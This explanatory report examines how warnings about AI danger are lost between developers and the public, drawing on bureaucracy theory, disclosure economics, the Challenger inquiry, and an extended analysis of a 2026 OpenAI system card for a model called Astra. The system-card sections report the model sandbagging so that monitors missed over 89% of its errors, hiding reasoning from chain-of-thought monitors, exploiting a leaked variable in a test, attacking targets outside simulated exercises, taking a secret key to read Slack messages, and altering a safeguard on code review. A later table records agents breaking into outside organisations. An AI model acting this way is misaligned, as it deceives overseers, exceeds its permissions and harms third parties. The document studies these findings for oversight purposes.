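# Keeping Information about AI Danger Intact between Developers and the Public

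## How warnings about danger are lost between insiders and the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its employees are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon, because they train, test and use it inside the company before anyone else has access. Everyone else depends on what the company or its employees pass on. This information reaches them through a fairly small number of channels: the system card (a report the developer publishes with a new model), legally required reports, outside evaluators, whistleblowers, and people who resign and talk to journalists. Filtering is the loss or change of information along a channel, whether or not anyone intends it.

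Economists and political scientists studied filtering, mostly in government offices, long before AI companies existed. Their results explain much about where a warning is likely to get lost and why some obvious fixes help less than one would hope.

### Who knows and who needs to know

Knowledge of an AI model's dangers is spread across different people at the company developing it. A researcher who probes the model has the transcripts and a sense of how it failed. The safety team has results from many tests and knows which ones it had no time to run. Executives know the release date and the legal exposure, and mostly read summaries. Outside evaluators, if the company hires any, see what their contract allows. Together, these people still know far more than anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes developers as having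 the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks.

People need information about AI danger for different purposes. A regulator has to decide whether to step in. An organisation whose systems a model could attack needs technical detail, possibly within hours. Legislators want to know whether an event is part of a pattern, and the public needs an honest idea of how large the risk is. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. They expect this reporting to improve developers' own risk decisions too.

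Suppose a researcher finds that a model completed a simulated break-in in 7 of 20 attempts. The safety team compares the result with a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous. The company then runs more evaluations, works on safeguards and conducts an internal review before someone decides what to disclose. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces roughly this sequence through the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After the system card is published, a journalist or a regulator's analyst writes a shorter account of it, and a legislator's aide shortens that account further.

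Outsiders can hardly check what happens inside an AI company. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), verification rests largely with the developers and with evaluators under contract to them. In the United States, government notification depended partly on each company's own promises. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that Anthropic would notify a federal body if a model required more than the company's ASL-2 level of protection. Google DeepMind had written that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed unmitigated material risk, wording that leaves the company considerable discretion over whether to do so.

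### Five kinds of loss

Information about danger can fail in five ways, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another.

Warnings are lost most simply when someone withholds them. For example, 3M and DuPont concealed the health effects of their products, according to *Corporate interests often obscure the real impacts of their products*, The Daily Climate's digest of an article by the public health researchers Nicholas Chartres and Lisa Bero.

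Delayed information arrives after the decisions it could have changed. Litigation eventually revealed what cigarette companies knew, and the companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that by then the consequences for public health were devastating.

A diluted warning is still true when it reaches the public, but weaker than the original. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares Big Tech's influence on universities with Big Tobacco's, cites the article.

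People can distort a warning as they pass it on, changing its meaning. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes an example. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But the engineers had never meant the seal to erode at all, so officials were reporting evidence that the design had failed as a measure of its safety.

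A warning can arrive intact and still be rejected because the receiver doesn't believe it. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

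A duty to publish warnings discourages companies from withholding them and perhaps from delaying them. It does little to ensure that the warnings are believed, and a company can comply by publishing a weakened version.

### What a chain of officials does to a message

The economist Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before he wrote *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. One of his themes was what he called "whispering down the lane". In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. This part of his argument doesn't assume that anyone distorts the message deliberately. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people passed a story or a picture along a line, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable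 cat. Bartlett noticed that his subjects were often quite satisfied with their accuracy.

Tullock's other argument concerns incentives. According to a summary in Mises Wire, the outlet of a libertarian institute, promotion depends on pleasing one's superior. Subordinates who know this have a reason to report what their superiors want to hear. Random errors would sometimes exaggerate a danger, but errors made to please a superior mostly understate it. Anthony Downs's *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a paper for the RAND Corporation, likewise concludes that officials distort what they relay, that the distortions often accumulate from level to level, and that the people at the top may end up with an overly optimistic picture that also reflects their own preconceptions.

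If each level of an organisation passes on a fraction *a* of what it receives, then *aⁿ* remains after *n* levels. If six levels each pass on half, 1/64 remains, or about 1.6%. Even a careful organisation whose six levels each pass on 90% loses nearly half (0.9⁶ is about 0.53).

The 1/64 figure illustrates how quickly moderate losses compound, but nobody measured it. The multiplication rule behind it comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends the rule against Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, who held that errors only add up in proportion to the length of the chain. The defence seems right that a level can only pass on correctly what reached it correctly. But the rule also assumes that nobody along the way repairs errors, and a manager who knows that a certain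 team always understates its problems can correct for it. Shortening a report doesn't always lose important information either. An executive cannot read every transcript, and a two-page memo that still reports the 7 break-ins out of 20 has kept what matters.

Measurements exist for governments. *Hierarchy and Information*, a World Bank working paper by Rogger and Somani, compared public officials' beliefs with objective data and found that 49% of officials were off by at least half of the true figure. Briefing officials directly reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest gain that depended on each organisation's incentives. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) used internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and its superiors to document how officials distorted their upward reports of citizens' online complaints.

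AI developers differ from ministries and Chinese counties, and Downs left profit-making companies out of his theory. But he included company departments whose output no market can price, such as Chevrolet's public relations office. A safety team fits that description fairly well, because nobody buys its findings. Its members also depend for promotion on superiors who have a product to ship.

### Several channels, and what makes them independent

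Downs recommended redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels. He wrote that these look wasteful, but leaders need them to check how much the official channel distorts information. *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), which developed his theory further, includes a third remedy: messages that are hard to alter in transit. A phrase like "some capability in constrained settings" can become milder with every rewrite, while "7 of 20" can't be softened without falsifying it. Attaching the original finding to every summary has a similar effect.

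Channels that bypass the hierarchy seldom arise by themselves, so somebody has to build them and protect the people who use them. In the bureaucracies that Liang models, the expert cannot talk to the decision-maker directly, and the decision-maker cannot skip a level to ask the expert.

If three channels each deliver a given warning 30% of the time and fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. At least one therefore delivers the warning about 66% of the time, roughly twice as often as a single channel would.

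Now suppose a single cause can block all three channels. The company's lawyers must approve the system card, the outside evaluator's report and the briefing for the regulator, and half of the time they stop all three. If each channel delivers 60% of the time when the lawyers do not intervene, each still delivers 30% of the time overall. The chance that at least one delivers is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%. If the three always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%, the same as with one channel.

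*Robust communication on networks* (2020) makes the same point using game theory. If all communication must pass through one fixed intermediary, that intermediary can block any outcome it dislikes. With three separate paths, believing the majority works as long as the intermediaries forward what they receive, but they may have stakes in the outcome too. A long list of channels can hide a person or office able to stop a warning alone, so the number of such people or offices matters more than the number of channels.

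Even when a warning is delivered, people may not act on it. According to a Brookings commentary on the US Department of Energy, half of Washington had heard about the security weaknesses at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The top of the department had meanwhile grown from 10 layers and 56 senior executives to 18 layers and 143 senior executives, and it was hard to find anyone accountable.

### Senders with something at stake

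The senders discussed so far have mostly been people who want to get a message through. A developer may instead want, for example, enough trust to keep selling and as little regulation as possible. Game theory describes fairly exactly how much a receiver can learn from such a sender, which depends on whether anyone can verify the sender's claims.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the case where reports cannot be verified in 1982, in what economists now call the theory of cheap talk. Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The developer knows the number, but the regulator does not and wants a response that matches it. The developer always prefers a response 0.1 milder. Exact reporting cannot last under these conditions. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger by 0.1, the regulator would learn to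 add 0.1, and the developer would then understate it by more.

A cruder language can still convey some information. The most informative one in this example has two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and the regulator responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. When the danger is lower it prefers to send "below 0.7", and when the danger is higher it prefers "above 0.7", so it has no reason to lie. But a danger of 0.05 and a danger of 0.65 produce the same reassuring message. Once the gap between the responses the two parties want reaches 0.25, no message can be informative.

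The regulator in this model knows exactly how far the developer's interests differ from its own. Its conclusions are right on average, but it loses detail. Real regulators know less about the developer, which makes the loss worse, though some developers presumably want much the same as the public, which reduces it.

The outcome is very different when claims can be verified. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, considered a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose developers' models have safety scores from 1 to 10, which the developers can either prove or keep to themselves. If outsiders assumed that silent developers averaged 5.5, every developer with a 6 or better would publish. The silent would then average 3, so the 4s and 5s would publish too, then the 3s, then the 2s. Only the 1s would have nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders could infer their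 score from their silence. On this argument, a disclosure law is hardly needed, because outsiders' scepticism about silence already gives developers a reason to publish.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can hide bad news by staying silent when outsiders cannot tell whether they have any news. An AI developer that says nothing may have a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe), and each developer has a result with probability one half. Outsiders then treat silence as a score of about 0.41, so every developer with a worse result stays silent. The hidden results average about 0.21. If outsiders know that 90% of developers have a result, the cut-off falls to about 0.24, and a smaller share of the developers with results can hide them.

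This seems to me the most useful of the three results for AI, because Dye's condition fits the industry well. Outsiders often do not know which tests a company ran, so a public record that a test took place would help even if the result had to stay confidential.

Disclosure rules can also change what people choose to find out. In *A model of public opinion management*, Patacconi and Vikander (2014) study a government whose officials gather the evidence for its policies. Secrecy is never the best rule in their model, but openness gives politicians a reason to interfere with how that evidence is gathered. By the same logic, a company that must publish every result has a reason to be careful about which tests it starts.

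### The shuttle estimates

Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report is the best-known record of information being filtered inside a technical organisation. Its figures are specific enough to test both the explanation that hierarchies lose information as it is passed along and the explanation that people distort it to suit their interests. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme ended in 2011 after losing two shuttles in 135 missions.

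For the main engines he collected estimates from people at different distances from the top:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers in the last row, yet the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 300. Distance from the hardware cannot fully explain the differences between the estimates, because nobody was closer to the engines than Rocketdyne's engineers, who were far more optimistic than Marshall's and worked for the company that sold the engines. Four numbers, some from informal interviews, are limited evidence, but they fit what one would expect if a sender's interests matter as well as the length of the reporting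 chain.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure without choosing between them. Management might have exaggerated to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or it might have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with its own engineers. Better communication from engineers to management would help only in the second case, because in the first the managers already know the danger.

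He also described how a standard can slip without anyone openly dropping it. Under the rule for certifying engine parts, two samples had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Then turbine blades began to crack. The certified limit for one set of blades became 1,375 seconds, the time at which a crack had been found, which eliminated the factor of two. Later the argument was that only a blade that broke clean through counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

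Feynman found no gradual self-deception in the work on the shuttle's flight software. A separate verification group took what he called an adversary attitude to the programmers, tested the code as a customer would, and treated every late error as serious. The agency and its management were the same, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as such a report can offer, although software is easier to test than a rocket engine. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they thought them expensive and no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

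### Four ways to manage information about risk

Carson Ezell and Benjamin Bucknall (2025) argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that developers control how information about their models' risks is produced and who receives it, and may have incentives to keep it from being produced, or to conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and sort these practices into four kinds.

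Companies can influence information generation, meaning what research people do and how they do it. Cigarette makers paid for science that suited them. An AI developer doesn't need to go that far. It can skip a dangerous-capability test, or run it with too little effort to find much.

Information visibility is control over who sees what, both inside and outside the company. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in young patients. The company settled and denied wrongdoing. *INDRA* (2026), which presents an AI tool for searching industry archives, assembles a timeline of manufacturers' efforts to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

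Perceived credibility concerns how others interpret evidence and whom they trust. The tobacco industry ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train employees and allies in its messages, and a search for the name in the archives returns 2,936 documents. Those associated with it included lawyers, farming organisations and executives of Eastman Kodak, which made material for cigarette filters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes the tobacco case as proof that transparency alone is insufficient, since companies can distort how the public understands evidence that anyone can read.

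Finally, information acknowledgment means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Tobacco industry attorneys, for example, held seminars on "caution in writing". If staff never write down that a product is dangerous, the company can later claim, with some plausibility, that it did not know, and investigators and whistleblowers have little evidence to cite.

The argument rests on precedent and on the incentive to conceal, and that incentive is weaker evidence than a concealed document would be. AI developers also publish much about their own models' failures, which cigarette companies did not. Still, the categories cover more than the five kinds of loss above, which all assume somebody already has the information. Ezell and Bucknall list seven policy options: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection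 for those who report risks, wider legal privileges, and mandatory experiments. Protecting whistleblowers and limiting confidentiality help once someone has run the test. If nobody has, only scientific oversight, outside risk assessments or mandatory experiments will produce anything to report.

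## System cards and research papers, the information companies choose to publish

When a frontier developer releases a new model, outsiders learn most of what they know about its dangers from the company's own system card. Some laws now require developers to publish safety information, but the company still runs most of the tests, chooses which results to publish and writes the text around them. System cards are a good place to see whether a company releasing a product will publish facts that count against it, and whether publishing them has any effect.

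OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a revealing case because it contains so much bad news. OpenAI published the card, which is tens of thousands of words long, on September 3, the day it began releasing Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in its safety framework, and that one of its main tools for catching misbehaviour works less well on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

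### How OpenAI produced the card

OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal Safeguards Report, not the system card, when deciding on the launch. The report also informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes the card's chapter on safeguards as a public summary of that report, without details that might help attackers. Omitting those details makes sense, but readers cannot tell what else the summary leaves out.

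Outside groups also tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Gray Swan examined its abilities or behaviour, and four private testing organisations looked for prompts that would get past its safeguards. Their findings appear in OpenAI's card as summaries. OpenAI disclosed there that Apollo had three days, with access to the model's written reasoning on only two of them, and that UK AISI was unable to finish some of its tests.

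David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He did so for "each major launch", according to his account in The Atlantic, which Mint quotes. That would include the report for Astra, which came out a month before he resigned. But he was reporting on his own employer's products, and the company's leadership made the release decisions.

OpenAI kept editing the card after the launch and logged the changes. On September 9 it added a warning that a model with no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere. It also removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On September 22 it corrected Astra's health scores because it had configured the test wrongly. The log is good practice, since silent edits would leave readers unable to compare versions. Still, anyone who wrote about Astra on launch day used a version with fewer caveats. The card's overview now states that Astra's awareness of being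 tested limits what the alignment results can show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page published on launch day, has no equivalent statement.

### What the tests found

Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. To check this, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the defences of an operating system's core within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because people may still be running unpatched copies.

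Irregular, a security company, got a less dramatic result than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published this result alongside its own, but the products are unnamed, so an outsider cannot work out why the two differ.

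The evidence on biology is thinner. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of whether a model could help a novice with a known biological threat, so the company treats it as "High" in that field. Astra crossed none of the thresholds for "Critical", which covers helping an expert create a new threat. OpenAI says those thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In one older test, which OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target without being told how many do. Some intermediate versions worked out the number from a variable whose name contained "single_true". Outsiders know about this flaw only because OpenAI read the transcripts and chose to report it.

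Overall, OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning it more reliably does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI designed a test using very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at the highest effort setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

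UK AISI got less comforting results when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing fake identities to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The exercises involved no real systems, and Astra often suspected this, which makes the results weaker evidence of what it would do in a real setting.

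The same suspicion weakens the reassuring results. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI also published Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. But the seven-point overview at the front of the card, where many readers will stop, credits Astra with "staying within its authorized scope" and does not mention UK AISI's 12% figure.

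### Reasoning that is harder to read

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. A second AI model, the monitor, can read this text and flag problems, for example if the first model plans to cheat. OpenAI relies heavily on this monitoring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

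OpenAI's standard tests measure how well a monitor can tell what a model did. In one type, the testers plant a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears (the squared geometric mean of the two rates). A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

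Monitors that could read the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions scored lower at most output lengths. According to OpenAI, the main cause is that Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one exercise, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

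Nobody had asked Astra to fool the monitor in those tests. OpenAI also measured how well the model could control its reasoning on request, such as by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly.

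Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. UK AISI estimates that, without writing anything down, Sol solves half of mathematics problems that are 3.6 minutes long, while Astra solves half of those that are 30.9 minutes long. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

The most troubling result concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that checked the models' reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

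This affects how far readers can rely on other parts of the card. OpenAI rates Astra below Critical in biology because its scores were low, but a sandbagging model would also score low. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem, but it found no sign that Astra underperforms unless told to. The drop in serious flags from 73 to 34 has a similar weakness. The monitor based its judgments partly on the model's written reasoning, so some of the drop might come from Astra writing less down. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because severe misbehaviour such as deleting data also shows up in a model's actions.

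Other results show limits to the danger. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted shortcut, a monitor that could see everything caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide the long reasoning that difficult mathematics requires. OpenAI infers that evasion is mostly a risk in tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning, though UK AISI's measurements suggest that this set of tasks is growing quickly.

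### How the finding travelled

The drop in monitorability was summarized several times in a single day, so the wording of the summaries can be compared. In the body of the card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" and describes both the ordinary tests and the adversarial ones, in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. In the card's overview, OpenAI describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations".

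OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is narrower still. It introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and much further down explains that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". It omits the word "largely" and doesn't mention the ordinary tests.

The card shows that Astra can become hard to monitor without being asked to. In one version of the hacking test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the shortcut and only mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A reader of the announcement would conclude that Astra becomes hard to monitor only when somebody asks it to. The announcement does mention a decline and link to the card, so OpenAI hid nothing from a determined reader. The information was still clearly diluted,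 and each step of the dilution favours the company.

The press introduced errors in the other direction. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* said that Astra is "better at avoiding monitoring" and ended by saying that AI is "getting sneakier". That suggests intent, whereas most of the decline in OpenAI's ordinary tests came from shorter reasoning. Axios gave no figures, but it asked OpenAI and reported the company's explanation that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not deliberate. On that point, the article was closer to the system card than a reader might expect of a short news story.

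The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the system card rather than summaries of it, and included the lower scores of monitors with access to everything. Gizmodo also quoted the "substantial decrease". Readers of both got the finding without it being softened because the full text was public. This is the best argument for publishing long, tedious system cards, even if few people read them to the end.

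The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that might make Astra's thoughts less transparent, which OpenAI disputes, according to Axios. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) identifies the technique as looped Transformers, a design that passes a model's work through the same layers several times, so the model can do more thinking without writing it out. OpenAI writes in the card that it is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The card's section on training doesn't describe the architecture, so the card can't settle the dispute, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's claim on trust. Several of the experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki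 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

### Publishing a problem and releasing anyway

OpenAI justifies releasing Astra, a model it can monitor less well, by arguing that the model needs less monitoring. It calls alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer, and points to Astra's better record of respecting restrictions. The argument is coherent, but it depends on alignment tests that Astra often recognised as tests. A developer most needs to read a model's reasoning when it cannot be sure that the model's good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year reading a model's reasoning will very probably no longer be adequate for the purposes developers now use it for.

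OpenAI published the card after it had decided to release Astra, so the card could not have changed that decision. The findings do seem to have affected the terms of the release. OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra, with some gaps, and the public version refuses to write working attacks for known flaws. Publication can also influence later decisions by OpenAI, its customers and regulators. The company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It gives no figure for the limit but promises to share more in the coming months. Until it does, if the next card reports another large drop, nobody will be able to tell whether OpenAI has kept its word.

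Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the company's safety framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared on October 3, 2026. In the passages that Mint quotes, he argues that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and assumes, with "unimpeded optimism", that it can solve problems as they arise. He does not, in those passages, accuse the company of falsifying a report.

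Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong, and then strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models do. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* relays his example of autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. He wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant protections and slower planning, and to draw on the safety expertise of such fields. He also wants no one to build much more capable systems until new science has established that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

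OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also mentioned tighter security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. Voice of Sikkim reports that on September 28 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, which lends his reply some support. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, which fits Robinson's description of the pace.

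Robinson acknowledged that he hired a public relations firm but maintained that the decision to speak was his alone. The firm's involvement is little evidence of whether he is right. His argument is a judgment about culture, which no test score could confirm or refute. It is relevant to system cards because he was in charge of telling the public about OpenAI's risks, and he concluded that this was not enough and that stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies.

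### Models without a launch

Developers write system cards for launches, but a model can cause harm before it launches. Employees use new models to write code and run experiments, often with access to internal systems. In the simulated replay of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra once took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. In another case, it altered a safeguard that kept unreviewed code out of production.

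OpenAI devotes a short section of the card to its own use of Astra. Its safety framework required safeguards even inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all use of the model with tools, and restricted access for an initial period before more employees could use it for coding. It paused work that did not comply. This is more than outsiders usually learn about internal deployment. OpenAI had also published safety updates before the launch, but it released the full account only when it launched the product.

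Developers usually publish test results when they launch a model, so the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's launch removed the usual occasion for publishing them. Voice of Sikkim could tell its readers only one thing about the tests, that the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, had reportedly said the model did poorly on alignment and showed more deception. Those are the results outside researchers would most want to study in detail. A rule that covered only released models would even reward a developer for keeping a dangerous one in-house.

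Tying disclosure to internal use would close part of this gap. A developer could report when employees start using a model that crosses a danger threshold, what the model can access, and which tests it passed first. Companies could fairly object that such reports would reveal their plans to rivals and help thieves choose which model to steal. That is a good reason to send some details to a government office in confidence, but hardly a reason to withhold the reports entirely.

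### Comparing companies

In 2025, critics often complained that a model had no card at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and added a card in August. OpenAI's practice has since changed. When it launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, 2026, it added an appendix about them to the Astra card the same day. It tested Luna less thoroughly, leaving it out of the measurements of control over reasoning.

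In October 2025 Anthropic tried a different format, publishing a pilot risk report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or that of its users. A system card is mostly a collection of results that readers must piece together themselves. In the risk report, Anthropic argued step by step for a single conclusion, that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and METR, an outside evaluator, published a review of the argument. This format lets critics challenge a particular step. In the Astra card, by contrast, the claim that better alignment makes up for weaker monitoring takes up a few sentences, and the evidence for and against it is spread across several chapters.

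*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares companies more systematically. It awards up to 100 points, one for each item a company discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new items and companies added to the index. The scores also measure openness in general, including about training data and computing power, so a company can score well without publishing any worrying test results. A developer with a frank card like Astra's could still get only a middling score.

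### Who approves the research papers

System cards describe particular products, while companies' research papers can reveal problems that affect a whole class of models. Companies also decide which of these papers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some of the current and former researchers it interviewed said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it stops papers about security flaws and said it regularly publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy.

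Delaying publication can be right when a paper describes an attack that still works. Delay is harder to defend when the finding is only embarrassing, and outsiders who haven't seen the paper cannot tell which reason applied. Google's earlier request that its scientists "strike a positive tone" shows that avoiding embarrassment can be a motive.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote when he left that the team was drifting from rigorous analysis towards advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it is putting AI into the world. OpenAI also said that it had expanded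 its economic research under a chief economist. Both accounts could be true, since a larger team can publish more papers and still avoid the unwelcome ones. A public log recorded the edits to the Astra card, but no such log shows which studies a company discourages at the start.

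## How the AI agent break-ins of 2026 became known

A developer has less control over when news of an accident comes out than over when it publishes a system card, because the victim may notice the accident first. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing, although nobody at the companies had intended it. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The table shows how long the news took to reach the developer, the victim and the public, and includes a UK government report as a benchmark for speed.

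| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after 9 days | July 20, the same day | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI, that its agents were responsible | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, after 54 days | September 10, 29 days later | By September 24, from Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
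| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | – | July 30, from Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
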